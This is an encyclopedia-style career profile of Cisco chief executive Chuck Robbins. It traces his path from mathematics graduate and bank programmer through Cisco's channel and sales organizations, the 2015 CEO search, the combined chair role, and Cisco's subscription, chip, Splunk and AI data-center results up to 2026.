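# Chuck Robbins: career from UNC mathematics graduate to chair and CEO of Cisco

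## From a mathematics degree to head of sales at Cisco, 1987–2015

Charles H. "Chuck" Robbins is an American businessman who has been chief executive of Cisco Systems since July 2015 and chair of its board since December 2017. Before becoming chief executive, he earned a mathematics degree, worked in computing at a bank for five years, and spent 23 years in sales, the last 17 and a half at Cisco.

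Cisco makes computer networking equipment. Sandy Lerner and Leonard Bosack, a Stanford University couple, started the company in 1984, and by 2025 it had about 90,400 employees and $56.7 billion in revenue, according to ITPro's *Channel focus*. Its core products are switches and routers. A switch connects the computers, phones and printers within one network, such as on one floor of an office, and passes each piece of data to the right device. A router connects separate networks, reading the destination address on each packet of data and picking the next network along the way. The internet is physically many networks with routers between them. Cisco's customers are companies, governments, telephone carriers and, lately, the operators of very large data centers. Robbins described the business as "We securely connect everything" in The Verge's *Cisco CEO Chuck Robbins wants data centers in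 space*, an interview from the spring of 2026.

Most of those buyers order through channel partners, outside firms that resell, install or support a manufacturer's products and are known collectively as "the channel". A school district that wants a new network typically signs a contract with a partner, which designs the network, orders and installs the equipment, and handles support calls. Robbins spent eight of his years at Cisco managing the company's dealings with these firms.

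### Chapel Hill, the bank and Wellfleet

The fullest list of his posts is his own LinkedIn profile, which WRAL TechWire, a North Carolina business news site, printed in May 2015.

| Dates in the profile | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 1987 – Jul 1992 | North Carolina National Bank (NCNB) | Application developer |
| Jul 1992 – Dec 1996 | Wellfleet Communications | Sales |
| Dec 1996 – Dec 1997 | Ascend Communications | Sales |
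| Dec 1997 – Nov 1998 | Cisco | Account manager |
| Nov 1998 – Oct 1999 | Cisco | Regional manager |
| Oct 1999 – Aug 2002 | Cisco | Operations director, US channels |
| Dec 2002 – Nov 2005 | Cisco | Vice president, US channels |
| Dec 2005 – Nov 2007 | Cisco | Segment vice president, US channels |
| Dec 2007 – Jul 2009 | Cisco | Senior vice president, US commercial |
| Aug 2009 – Jul 2011 | Cisco | Senior vice president, US enterprise, commercial and Canada |
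| Aug 2011 – Oct 2012 | Cisco | Senior vice president, Americas |
| From Dec 2012 | Cisco | Senior vice president, worldwide field operations (head of worldwide sales) |

Robbins attended the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill from 1983 to 1987 and earned a Bachelor of Science in mathematical sciences. Descriptions of the degree vary. Cisco's current biography, *Chuck Robbins*, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics with a concentration in computer science, and "Bachelor of Mathematics" also appears online. The university's *Distinguished Alumna and Alumnus Award* page confirms the type of degree, listing "Charles H. Robbins (B.S. 1987)" among past recipients. He was one of five people to receive the award in 2022. The university gives it to former students for "an outstanding contribution to humanity in any walk of life", on the recommendation of its Faculty Council and with the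 approval of its trustees.

Robbins went straight from Chapel Hill to North Carolina National Bank, a Charlotte bank that later became part of Bank of America. He told the San Jose Mercury News that he wrote applications for an IBM mainframe there and that in his heart he is "absolutely a geek" (*New Cisco Systems CEO Chuck Robbins seeks to speed up networking giant*, 2015).

William Seifert, a founder of Cisco's competitor Wellfleet, described how Robbins moved from the bank into sales in *sales growth*, a 2023 post on Behind the Towers, his blog about Wellfleet. By Seifert's account, Robbins compared Cisco's and Wellfleet's routers for the bank. He judged Wellfleet's better on reliability, performance and room to grow, and recommended that the bank standardize on them. He then asked Wellfleet's salesman, Bob Boone, about a job there. Dick Eyestone, who ran Wellfleet's southern sales region,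 interviewed and hired him. Robbins became the account manager for his old employer, the salesperson responsible for that customer, and also won the business of Wachovia, another bank.

This is a former rival's recollection, written about thirty years later on a blog whose tagline calls Wellfleet "the greatest startup company, ever". Its verdict on the routers probably deserves less weight for that reason, but the outline matches what Robbins has said himself. According to TBPN Digest's *Chuck Robbins on Cisco's AI summit, geopolitics at Davos* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave to the talk show TBPN, he started at the bank as a programmer in COBOL, a language for business software. He noticed local area networks spreading, bought a magazine about them on the way home, and moved into network management. A Wellfleet salesman's nice car and house had made him think sales might pay.

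The interview also helps with a small puzzle about the bank years. Robbins's profile has "application developer" for the whole five years, while Seifert remembers a "network engineer". If the summary is accurate he was first one and then the other, and simply never updated the title. (Seifert's story has a sour ending for Wellfleet, incidentally. John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, later told the bank's head that Cisco would like to deposit $10 million with him, but shouldn't the bank become a Cisco customer first? The bank tore out the Wellfleet equipment.)

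Wellfleet merged with another network company, SynOptics, in 1994 to form Bay Networks, which is why Cisco's biographies name Bay and not Wellfleet. They also make his early jobs sound a little more senior than the evidence supports. The official biography Cisco issued in 2015, reprinted by WRAL TechWire, says Robbins "held management positions" at Bay and Ascend. His own profile lists only "sales" at both companies, and Seifert describes him as an account manager, a job that involves managing customers rather than staff. Trade reports from 2002 and 2007 mention "various sales and management positions", in nearly identical wording that looks like it came from a company handout. He may well have supervised people at some point in those five and a half years, but the specific evidence is for sales work, and Cisco hired him as an account manager again in December 1997.

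### The channel he took over

Robbins spent a year in sales at Cisco and another as a regional manager, then moved to the channel organization as an operations director in October 1999. He was responsible for sales, support and operations in Cisco's enterprise channel business from Pennsylvania to Louisiana, and for its federal government channel worldwide, according to *Cisco Names Insider To Run U.S. Channels* in CRN, a magazine for technology resellers. When his next promotion made him head of US channels, CRN's *Cisco Picks Insider to Manage Domestic Channels* reported that, according to Cisco, these were two of the three best-performing areas in its US channel organization in the previous fiscal year.

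Spring 2002 is the safest date for this appointment, because CRN reported it at the time, about a month before Cisco's partner conference of April 2002, and interviewed Robbins in the post later that year. His LinkedIn profile gives December 2002, and his official biography gives 2003.

He arrived during a dispute over money that is hard to understand without knowing how a partner program works.

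A partner program is a manufacturer's set of rules for deciding what discount each partner gets. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a switch has a list price of $10,000 and a partner can buy it for $6,000. If the partner sells it for $7,000, the $1,000 difference has to pay for the engineer who spent days working out what the customer needed. A competitor who skipped that work can offer the same switch for $6,200 and take the order.

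In 2002 telephone carriers competed with Cisco's ordinary partners by selling Cisco equipment at or below cost to win long contracts for running customers' networks. The partners could not match them. Through many of the changes it made to its partner program in these years, Cisco tried to pay partners for engineering instead of for selling equipment.

Cisco certifies its partners as Premier, Silver or Gold according to what their staff can do. *Shock and Awe at Cisco's Channel Partner Summit* (Swoyer, 2006) described rules that required all three to be able to deliver routing, switching, wireless networks and security together. Phone and messaging systems were optional for Premier and Silver partners but required for Gold. A partner could also earn an Express, Advanced or Master specialization in a single technology. In 2001, Cisco had dropped an older program that rewarded volume, according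 to Channel Daily News, a Canadian trade publication. Paul Mountford, who ran Cisco's channels worldwide, told the publication that Cisco "didn't go out and fire" partners, but he said the number certified fell from more than 6,300 to 2,400 in two years, or by about 62 percent.

Cisco also pays partners rebates after a sale. The Value Incentive Program, introduced in early 2003, returned 10 percent on internet telephony and security products. According to CRN's *Cisco Launches Rebates For Emerging Technology SPs*, to qualify for the telephony rebate a partner had to hold the right specialization, buy at least $300,000 of the products within six months, and score 4.16 out of 5 for customer satisfaction on every qualifying project. The rebate on the minimum purchase was about $30,000. Cisco deliberately made partners wait until the end of the six months, because a partner sure of the money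 on the day of the sale would be tempted to pass it on to the customer as a discount, leaving the partner's margin as thin as before.

Deal registration deals most directly with the competitor who skipped the work. Cisco (2004) set out the procedure when it launched its Opportunity Incentive Program:

1. A partner finds a possible sale and registers it online, with the name of the decision maker, the budget and the project's specifications.
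2. Cisco checks that the business is really new, meaning that the sale is not already in its own sales forecast and no other partner has registered it.
3. If Cisco approves, the partner has six months to close the deal.
4. A partner who closes in time gets an extra discount or a rebate, depending on the region.

In the invented example above, an extra $500 discount would let the partner who did the engineering buy the switch for $5,500, match the rival's price of $6,200 and keep $700.

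Partners seem to have taken up both programs. By 2006, Cisco reported that bookings under the rebate had grown 60 percent in a year and that the number of registered deals closed by partners had risen 340 percent, though Channel Daily News did not give the starting number. The rebate lasted until January 24, 2026, when Cisco folded it into a single new incentive.

### What Robbins changed

Edison Peres, a vice president in the worldwide channel group, presented the rebate program, and Mountford presented deal registration. Robbins invented neither, although deal registration grew out of a US trial for a piece of security software while he ran US channels. He mostly contributed to how Cisco's salespeople and partners worked together, and the best account of this is a 2002 interview, CRN's *Cisco Forges Ahead With New Engagement Plan*.

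Until then, partners told the magazine, Cisco's corporate sales team would typically work out the details of a purchase with the customer and only then hand over a list of partners who could take the order. A partner brought in that late could compete only on price. Under what Cisco called the value engagement model, its salespeople were to involve a partner from the beginning, so that the partner could include its own services, which carry better margins than hardware, in the deal. Robbins's teams also drew up a plan for each region showing each partner's strengths, and looked for promising markets that no partner had the skills to serve. Cisco wrote "playbooks", starting with internet telephony, that set out what a service should include and how many people it takes to provide it. It also gave its sales staff an internal course on how partners make money.

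The plan covered only sales that Cisco and a partner pursued together, so it left out the nearly 22 percent of Cisco's revenue that came from deals that partners had found on their own. Some partners also suspected that the regional plans would turn into a short list of favorites. Robbins denied it ("it's not an attempt to eliminate partners"), but the number of certified partners was falling by thousands at the time. Chambers and other executives had asked the carriers to stop selling below cost, and partners told CRN that they had not run into such offers for some months. However, customers had got used to the low prices and kept asking for them.

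Later in the job, Robbins took on a different complaint, that partners could not find enough engineers and kept poaching one another's. Channel Insider's *Cisco to Lend Partners an HR Hand* reported that he headed a Cisco effort to help partners recruit, train and keep staff. At the 2006 partner conference, he compared its matching of partners with engineering students to speed dating.

Davis (2007), in *Cisco Shuffles Channel Execs*, credited Robbins with an 86 percent increase in Cisco's sales through the channel since 2002, and put the channel's share of the company's US business at 93 percent. Growth of roughly 12 percent a year is good, but 2002 was a low point for the whole industry after the dot-com crash, and any competent channel chief would have achieved some of it. The 93 percent share is even weaker evidence of his performance. Mountford had already put the channel's share of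 enterprise and commercial business at more than 92 percent in early 2004, and the big shift from direct selling to partners had happened under an earlier channel head, Tom Mitchell.

Partners' comments when he left are better evidence, even allowing for the politeness they owed him. Jere Brown, who ran the American arm of the reseller Dimension Data, said in CRN's *Cisco Seeking New U.S. Channel Chief* that Robbins knew his business and had pushed a good deal of innovation through the channel organization, then complained that "we're still doing a lot of things manually". Robbins's boss, Keith Goodwin, praised him for listening to partners, taking their grievances back to Cisco and arguing their case.

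### From US sales to the whole sales force

In December 2007 Robbins went back to managing salespeople, as head of US commercial sales. His team of 1,300 called on customers with fewer than 1,500 employees. All of those sales went through partners, so his job still involved working with them. In August 2009 he also took charge of sales to large US companies and in Canada.

Robbins took a larger step in 2011, when Cisco restructured, cut its nine sales regions to three, and gave him the Americas, with more than 8,500 employees and about half of the company's $43 billion in revenue. In an interview that year, Berndtson's *Q&A* for CRN, he said the old arrangement had forced partners in the United States to deal with four or five separate Cisco teams, each with its own priorities. Now he could move people and money between those teams. He also acknowledged that his staff had not understood a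 new incentive for partners and were slow to approve deals under it, so he and the channel heads made training on it compulsory. On Hewlett-Packard's low prices, he said Cisco had always had competitors, including Wellfleet and Bay Networks.

Robbins became head of worldwide sales in December 2012, his eighth promotion in exactly 15 years. The fact box in the Mercury News interview wrongly lists him in that post "for more than 17 years", which was his whole time at Cisco. Fore (2026) reported in *Cisco CEO Chuck Robbins says interviews for promotions are ‘stupid’* that Robbins sees no point in interviewing internal candidates whom the company has watched for a decade. His test is whether their peers would find the choice obvious.

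In the new job, he led 18,000 employees. When the board named him chief executive in May 2015, Cisco (2015) said his organization brought in $47 billion in business a year, more than $40 billion of it through the partner program. That share, at least 85 percent, is in line with the "more than 80 percent" of annual revenue that Cisco reported in 2008.

According to the company biography, Robbins was "instrumental in helping build" this program during his years in US and Canadian channels. That is fair, but the $40 billion is a worldwide figure from 2015, and Mountford and then Goodwin ran the worldwide program in those earlier years. Cisco also called him a key architect of its strategy for commercial customers, and he had at least run the American part of that business himself. By then the segment made up 25 percent of Cisco's business and had grown 8 percent over the year to the latest quarter.

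Less evidence exists for his role in two acquisitions, Meraki, which makes networking equipment that customers manage over the internet, and Sourcefire, a security company. Cisco called him "a sponsor" of both purchases in its announcement and "a key sponsor" in its biography of him. In corporate usage, a sponsor is a senior executive who backs a project inside the company, which can mean anything from finding the target to supporting it in a meeting. Hackett (2015), in *Why Cisco’s board chose Chuck Robbins to lead as CEO*, took the two deals as a clue to what Robbins might do next but attributed the claim to the company biography, so it still depends on Cisco's own account.

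## How Robbins became chief executive in 2015 and chair in 2017

Cisco's board of directors chose Robbins as chief executive after a 16-month search that began in January 2014. John Chambers had held the job since January 1995. According to Network Computing, Chambers had joked for many months about stepping down, but Cisco would not discuss a successor until it had one to announce.

Almost all the evidence on how the board chose Robbins comes from the board itself, which had an incentive to make the process look thorough and harmonious. The main source is a blog post that Cisco published with the announcement, written by Roderick McGeary, the director who led the search, and Francine Katsoudas, Cisco's head of human resources. *Cisco names Chuck Robbins as CEO; John Chambers to become executive chairman* (Nusca, 2015) identifies Katsoudas as a board member, but she signed the post as an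 executive. A month later she had a place on Robbins's leadership team, so part of the account comes from someone who would soon report to him.

### The search, January 2014 to May 2015

The board left the design of the search to its compensation committee: McGeary, Carol Bartz, Michele Burns and Brian Halla. Early on, it adopted five principles, in paraphrase:

1. Run a thorough, well-managed transition that would look highly successful in hindsight.
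2. Set clear criteria for a chief executive for the next decade and beyond.
3. Assess and develop the other leaders who would matter during and after the change.
4. Keep the process confidential, limit the distraction to the business and treat the candidates fairly.
5. Pick someone who could deliver in the short term and also set a strategy for ten years.

Most of this would apply to any large company. The fifth principle probably mattered most in practice, because the directors came to think that the new leader would have to move fast and that an insider could do that more easily.

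The committee wrote a profile of the person it wanted and hired Spencer Stuart, an executive search firm. The firm looked for and evaluated outside candidates, and interviewed the internal ones so the board could compare the two groups. Cisco also put its top leaders through 360-degree reviews, which collect opinions from a manager's superiors, peers and subordinates. The board then cut the list to a few names. Each of the nine independent directors interviewed every internal candidate one-on-one for several hours, and the candidates wrote plans for the company. In March 2015 the leading candidates presented these plans to the board at a meeting lasting several days, and the directors shortened the list of outsiders again.

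The directors then held a straw vote by secret ballot, and all of them named the same person as the strongest internal candidate. Fortune (2015) reported this as the decision to pick Robbins, but the directors spent the following weeks comparing the top internal and external candidates once more. They then agreed, again unanimously, that the right person was already at Cisco. They voted formally on Friday, May 1, and made Robbins a director the same day. Cisco announced the choice on Monday, May 4, and he took over on July 26.

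It is hard to judge how seriously the board considered outsiders. McGeary and Katsoudas describe long interviews between directors and internal candidates but none with external ones, and McGeary wrote that the board grew "increasingly comfortable" with the insiders as the search went on. The board may have considered outsiders mainly to compare the insiders against them.

Chambers's part is also a little unclear. Katsoudas wrote that Chambers saw his role as developing and presenting candidates and trusted the board to choose. But he still chaired the board, and according to Hackett he told reporters that Robbins had pulled ahead of the other candidates over the last ten months, which would put the start of Robbins's lead around July 2014. Cisco's statements differ on who began the search. In 2015 McGeary wrote that the board had, but in Cisco (2017), the release about Chambers's departure,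 Bartz credited Chambers. Bartz was paying a farewell tribute, so McGeary's version is safer.

### Why Robbins, and who was surprised

McGeary attributed the choice to Robbins's authentic leadership, fit with the culture, technical acumen and vision for Cisco. In the announcement, Bartz, then the board's lead independent director, praised his ability to "connect vision, people and ideas". Chambers said Robbins knew every segment, technology area and region of the company and could turn strategy into results. These compliments are broad, and nobody outside the board can compare him with the other candidates, because Cisco never released their names. Chambers's claim about Robbins's knowledge of the company has the most support, since Robbins had spent 17 years there and was running its worldwide sales.

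Bailey (2015) wrote in the Associated Press story *Cisco CEO Chambers to step down, Robbins named successor* that the board had bypassed some of Chambers's better-known lieutenants, and that the choice surprised outsiders who saw Robert Lloyd as the likely successor. Hackett also wrote that some had considered Lloyd a frontrunner. Lloyd was Cisco's president of development and sales, and Gary Moore was president and chief operating officer, while Robbins was one of several senior vice presidents, so the surprise was reasonable on titles alone. But Chambers had joined Cisco in 1991 as head of sales, so the board was again choosing someone from that part of the company.

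Resellers knew Robbins much better than the general press did. One told CRN, in a remark Fortune quoted, that he had "a warmth and connection with people" rarely seen in chief executives of such companies. Cisco's shares rose only 17 cents, to $29.30, on the day of the announcement.

Chambers contrasted the two men on a call with reporters that Hackett described. "I tend to be more command and control," he said, and he told people to "make it so". Robbins, he said, "makes the process part of his decision". Chambers also mentioned Robbins's ability to coordinate complicated solutions. Fortune, in its own words rather than a partner's, also praised Robbins's listening skills. Chambers was not a neutral judge of his successor, though, and he was laughing at himself a little.

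Robbins told reporters that the strategy was working but that Cisco could speed up parts of it, and he mentioned data analytics and network security. An analyst quoted by Hackett expected a bigger change, with the next chief executive paring Cisco down after Chambers had bought so many companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Cisco names Chuck Robbins to succeed John Chambers as CEO* pointed to growing competition, especially in equipment for telephone companies.

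### A new team under an old chair

Robbins named his leadership team before he became chief executive. *Cisco's new CEO just named his leadership team* (Darrow, 2015) listed its members on June 4, a month after Cisco announced his appointment.

| Area | Executive in charge |
|---|---|
| Worldwide sales | Chris Dedicoat |
| Development | Pankaj Patel |
| Operations | Rebecca Jacoby |
| Finance | Kelly Kramer |
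| Technology and strategy | Hilton Romanski |
| Marketing | Karen Walker |
| Human resources | Francine Katsoudas |

Moore and Lloyd were both leaving. Padmasree Warrior, the chief technology officer, was also giving up her post but would stay as an adviser through the transition. All three may have stepped down because they were passed over for chief executive, but the search was secret, so nobody outside can say who was a finalist. Nobody on the new list was a president or chief operating officer, which suggests that Robbins wanted the heads of development, sales and operations to report to him directly.

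Dedicoat took over sales from Robbins. Cisco announced that Jacoby would retire in January 2018 and that Dedicoat would give up the sales job that July.

Chambers became executive chairman, a board chair who also works for the company. While Robbins ran the business, Chambers led the board, supported Robbins, and met customers and governments, focusing on what Cisco called country digitization, its work with national governments on digital projects. He told reporters that he would spend at least half his time on the role.

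On paper, this put Robbins in an awkward position. Chambers, his predecessor and former boss, now led the board that judged his work, and had just told him in front of reporters that he was excited to be his "coach". But both of Chambers's presidents were on their way out before Robbins started, which suggests that he had a fairly free hand. The only public evidence of how the two men settled any disagreements is a list of duties.

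### Chambers leaves and Robbins takes the chair

The arrangement lasted a little over two years. On September 13, 2017, Chambers notified the board that he would not stand for re-election as a director, according to Cisco's *Form 8-K* (2017), a notice that US companies file with the securities regulator after important events. He would remain executive chairman until his term ended at the annual meeting on December 11, when the board planned to make Robbins chair. Cisco announced this on September 18. It gave Chambers the honorary title of chairman emeritus and said that ten of the eleven remaining directors would be independent. Fortune (2017) wrote that Robbins would become "executive chairman", but the title in the filing is chairman.

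At the meeting, shareholders elected Robbins to the board with 94 percent of the votes cast for or against him, according to Cisco's *Form 8-K* (2017). The directors choose the chair from among themselves, and the filing covers only the shareholders' votes, so the date of his election as chair, December 11, comes from Cisco's biography of him. That date is consistent with the plan in the September filing and with Cisco's announcement about Dedicoat and Jacoby, made before the end of January, in which Cisco called Robbins "Chairman and CEO".

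### One person in both posts

A chair runs the board's meetings and shapes what the directors discuss and for how long. When the chief executive is also the chair, he leads the meetings of the people who are supposed to supervise him. He has only one vote, but outside directors work part-time and depend on management for most of what they know about the company, so controlling the agenda and the information gives him real influence.

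Combining the posts in 2017 returned Cisco to its earlier arrangement. Chambers had been both chair and chief executive until July 2015. During the two years when the posts were separate, the chair was still a Cisco employee, so shareholders who wanted an independent chair did not have one then either.

Kenneth Steiner, who held at least 500 of Cisco's 4.2 billion shares, asked the board to adopt a policy of choosing an independent chair whenever possible. His proposal, printed in Cisco's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2019), which explains what shareholders will vote on, allowed the board to wait until the next change of chief executive. He argued that an independent chair would oversee the chief executive better and could concentrate on improving the directors' performance, at almost no cost. He pointed out that Caterpillar and Wells Fargo had both moved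 to independent chairs, but offered no evidence that either company did better as a result.

Steiner also wrongly claimed that Bartz, Burns, Robbins and Steven West had each received more than 190 million votes against them at the 2018 meeting. Bartz was not on the ballot that year, and the numbers match the 2017 results. In 2018, only Robbins received more than 190 million votes against him.

The board replied that no single structure suits every company at all times and that it should stay free to choose. It argued that having Robbins speak as both chair and chief executive gave Cisco "strong unified leadership", while a strong lead independent director provided balance. The lead independent director comes from outside management and leads the other outside directors when the chair is not independent. Michael Capellas held the post in 2019, and Cisco (2023) still listed him in it.

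Much of the dispute is about whether that post is as good as an independent chair. Cisco's independent directors elect its holder to one-year terms. He can call meetings of the independent directors, which he leads without management present. He reviews and approves the full board's agendas, its schedule and the information that goes to directors. He also leads the board's yearly review of itself, helps the compensation committee organize its review of the chief executive, and steps in when the chair has a conflict of interest.

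That is most of what an independent chair would do. The main difference is that Capellas ran full board meetings only when Robbins was absent. His approval of the agenda is probably the strongest safeguard, since it directly limits the chief executive's control over what the board sees. How well it works depends on how willing the lead director is to refuse. Capellas had been on the board since 2006, long before Robbins became chief executive, so he did not owe Robbins his seat. However, some investors think that directors who serve that long grow too close to management.

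In September 2020 the dispute also became part of a lawsuit in which shareholders sued directors on the company's behalf. Renne Public Law Group's *Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2020) alleged that the board had breached its duties by failing to ensure an independent chair, though much of it concerned board diversity and compliance with anti-discrimination law.

Shareholders have voted on the idea several times. Steiner put earlier support at 27 percent. The table shows later results as percentages of the votes cast for and against, taken from Cisco's *Form 8-K* (2018), *Form 8-K* (2020) and its 2017 and 2025 voting results.

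| Annual meeting | For Robbins as director | For an independent chair |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 94.0% | No proposal |
| December 2018 | 93.6% | 35.4% |
| December 2020 | 91.7% | 32.6% |
| December 2025 | 90.9% | No proposal |

About a third of the vote is a sizable minority, but well short of the majority a proposal needs to pass. Most of the shareholders who voted for an independent chair objected to combining the two posts but still supported Robbins. In 2018, 1.12 billion shares backed the proposal, while only 224 million opposed him as a director or abstained, so at least 80 percent of the shares cast for the proposal were also cast for him.

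Stockholder support for Robbins has fallen by about three percentage points since 2017, which could have many causes besides his role as chair. In December 2025, stockholders re-elected him by roughly ten to one, and the only stockholder proposal did not concern the chair role. Cisco elects its directors every year and has set its next annual meeting for December 15, 2026 (Cisco, 2026).

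## Cisco under Robbins, 2015–2026

When Robbins took over in July 2015, Cisco was very profitable but growing slowly. It earned most of its money from one-time sales of switches and routers that customers kept for years. "I said we were going to change everything," he told MarketWatch about four years later, in an interview excerpted in Comms Business' *Is Cisco Working Now?* Under Robbins, Cisco attached software subscriptions to its hardware, funded a new family of networking chips, bought a software company for $28 billion, and pursued the operators of the largest data centers, whose business it had largely missed.

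### Subscriptions attached to switches

In June 2017 Cisco launched the Catalyst 9000, a line of switches for office networks, and required buyers to take a software subscription of at least three years with each switch. The basic software that moves data came with the switch and did not expire. The subscription covered tools to set up, monitor and secure the whole network from one place.

Consider a hypothetical switch that sells for $6,000 and lasts seven years. Under the old model, Cisco receives $6,000 at the start and little afterwards except support fees. A $500 annual subscription adds $3,500 over the switch's life, most of it profit, because each extra copy of the software costs almost nothing to make. Cisco has to wait to record that revenue, though, because accounting rules spread it over the subscription term. And because every buyer had to subscribe, early subscription sales were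 weak evidence that customers wanted the software.

Some people at Cisco thought the plan would fail. Robbins called them "hardware purists" in Semafor's *How Cisco's Chuck Robbins gets his team to disagree and commit*. When asked how he deals with executives who won't be persuaded, he answered, "You get rid of them." He also admitted that he should have hired people who had already led such a change at another company.

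In the quarter that ended in October 2025, subscriptions brought in $8 billion, or 54 percent of Cisco's revenue, according to Zacks' *Cisco's Q1 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise Y/Y, Shares Rise* (2025). Narcisi's *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges* (2026) put the share at 44 percent a year later. Robbins attributed the drop to a "hardware explosion", which mostly fits the figures. Subscription revenue was about $8.1 billion, or 44 percent of $18.5 billion, so it did not fall, though it hardly grew. Cisco had worked on recurring revenue for nine years, but its fastest growth in more than 15 years came from hardware sales.

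### Chips and the AI data center

The main chip in a switch or router decides where each packet of data goes next, and its speed limits the speed of the whole device. Many equipment makers buy these chips from suppliers such as Broadcom. Cisco had long designed some of its own, but different ones for different products. Robbins put $1 billion into Silicon One, a single design for both routers and switches, which Cisco unveiled in December 2019. Semafor reported that the investment took six years to show returns.

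A company that designs its own chips keeps the profit it would otherwise pay a supplier, and a shared design spreads the engineering cost over more products. Silicon One also gave Cisco something to sell to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers and buy AI equipment in bulk. They often write their own network software and want only the chip, or a switch without Cisco's software. Cisco had been late to cloud computing and had to win these buyers back. Robbins told Semafor that Cisco spent a long time listening to their complaints before it could prove itself.

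AI made data center operators much bigger customers. Training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. Operators therefore pay for fast switches and for optics, the parts that turn electrical signals into light for fiber cables. In January 2025 Robbins was still careful about promising growth like that of the chipmaker Nvidia. He said in Semafor's *Cisco's Chuck Robbins on engaging Trump and finding equilibrium* that he had lived through the dot-com bubble and had learned that in an exploding market "you can believe a lot of press clippings".

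In fiscal 2026, which ended on July 25, 2026, hyperscalers ordered $9.3 billion of AI equipment, $4 billion of it in the last three months, according to Cisco (2026). Cisco counts an order as revenue only when it delivers, and it delivered about $4 billion that year. In August it forecast $7.5 billion of this revenue for fiscal 2027, and in November it raised the forecast to $9 billion. Orders in fiscal 2026 exceeded deliveries by about $5.3 billion, so unless customers cancel, Cisco began fiscal 2027 with orders for well over half of the new forecast.

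These sales seem to bring in less profit per dollar. Cisco's gross margin on products, the share of the price left after the cost of making them, fell from 67.5 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 to 64.8 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, excluding stock compensation and some other costs. Hyperscalers buy in bulk and bargain hard, though a shortage of memory chips probably raised costs too. Overall profitability still improved, because operating expenses on the same basis rose only 5 percent while revenue rose 18 percent.

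### Splunk

In September 2023, Cisco agreed to buy Splunk for $157 a share in cash, about $28 billion in total. The acquisition, the largest in Cisco's history, closed on March 18, 2024. Splunk's software collects logs from servers, applications and network devices, and lets a company's staff search them for faults or signs of a break-in.

Cisco paid nearly seven times Splunk's annual revenue of about $4 billion. It got a large business whose revenue was already mostly recurring, and a product that its sales force and channel partners could offer to nearly every existing customer. Splunk could also analyze data from Cisco's network and security equipment.

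Splunk has so far added to Cisco's size much more clearly than to its growth rate. Cisco reports Splunk's sales within its security business and its observability business, which sells tools for monitoring how software is running. In fiscal 2026 security revenue grew 2 percent, to $8.2 billion, and observability revenue grew 4 percent, to $1.1 billion. In the latest quarter security grew 7 percent and observability 2 percent. Some of the slow growth may be due to timing, since a customer who moves to Splunk's cloud version pays over the term instead of up front.

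Since the Splunk deal, Robbins has bought smaller companies. In *Inside Cisco's AI Pivot*, Narcisi (2026) described three deals in 2026 meant to strengthen Cisco in security and in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. One of the companies, Galileo Technologies, makes tools for observing AI systems. Astrix Securities, another company whose purchase closed that summer, protects accounts used by software rather than people. Cisco spent a net $516 million on acquisitions in fiscal 2026, less than a fiftieth of the price of Splunk.

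### Eleven years of revenue

Fiscal 2015 ended the day before Robbins became chief executive, so it makes a clean starting point.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $49.2 billion | |
| 2020 | $49.3 billion | 0.1% |
| 2023 | $57.0 billion | 5.0% |
| 2024 | $53.8 billion | −5.6% |
| 2025 | $56.7 billion | 5.3% |
| 2026 | $63.3 billion | 11.8% |

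Revenue was flat for the first five years, partly because Cisco sold its television set-top box business in 2015 and partly because the pandemic hurt sales in 2020. It then rose to $57 billion in fiscal 2023, when Cisco shipped orders that parts shortages had delayed, and fell again while customers were installing that equipment. In fiscal 2025, Cisco's first full year with Splunk, revenue was still slightly below its fiscal 2023 level. Cisco's revenue rose by 15 percent between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2025 while US consumer prices rose by more than a third, so its revenue after inflation was lower than when Robbins took over.

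In the quarter that ended on October 24, 2026, Cisco's revenue rose 24 percent from a year earlier to $18.5 billion, and its net income rose from $2.9 billion to $4.6 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Cisco beats expectations, lifts guidance and forecasts AI infrastructure revenue to double*). Networking revenue rose 43 percent to $11.1 billion and accounted for more than nine-tenths of the increase in total revenue.

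Four times that quarter is an annual rate of about $74 billion. Cisco's annual rate when it named Robbins in 2015 was $48 billion, and going from one to the other in a little over eleven years takes growth of 3.9 percent a year:

(74 ÷ 48)^(1 ÷ 11.25) − 1 ≈ 0.039

Under Chambers, annual revenue grew from $1.2 billion to $48 billion in about twenty years, roughly 20 percent a year. That rate would have been much harder for Robbins to match because he started with far higher revenue. Growing 20 percent takes $9.6 billion in new sales from a base of $48 billion, compared with $240 million from a base of $1.2 billion. Chambers also started just as companies everywhere were connecting to the internet, and he bought many businesses.

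Cisco's revenue growth rate under Robbins depends heavily on the end date. Measured in full fiscal years, growth was 2.3 percent a year to 2026 but only 1.4 percent a year to 2025. About two-thirds of the rise from $48 billion to $74 billion came after July 2025. Part of the earlier rise came from acquiring Splunk. Fiscal 2024 included only about four months of Splunk's sales, and the other eight months' worth, about $2.8 billion, roughly equals Cisco's entire growth in fiscal 2025.

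Neither man's growth rate is a reliable measure of his skill. Robbins did not create the demand for AI data centers, but he funded Silicon One years before it paid off, and without it Cisco would have had much less to sell when that demand arrived. Cisco also missed out on sales during his first decade. Arista, a smaller rival that concentrated on switches for cloud companies, grew from $0.8 billion of revenue in 2015 to $7 billion in 2024, some of which could have gone to Cisco.

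Cisco's stock rose from $29.30 when the company named Robbins CEO to about $102 in November 2026. In the autumn of 2024, Cisco was still buying back shares at an average of $49.56, so more than two-thirds of the gain came in about the last two years.

### Is this a super cycle?

Robbins told investors in November 2026 that Cisco was "in the early stages of a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar networking super cycle". He means several years of unusually strong demand, with many customers replacing old equipment at the same time.

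In August, Robbins dismissed the idea that the cycle was already peaking. According to Millward (2026) in *Cisco Q4 Earnings*, he cited AI spending, security upgrades prompted by Anthropic's AI model Mythos, and preparation for quantum computers, which could eventually break some of today's encryption. He added that Cisco's switches, routers and wireless equipment for office networks were all due for replacement together for the first time.

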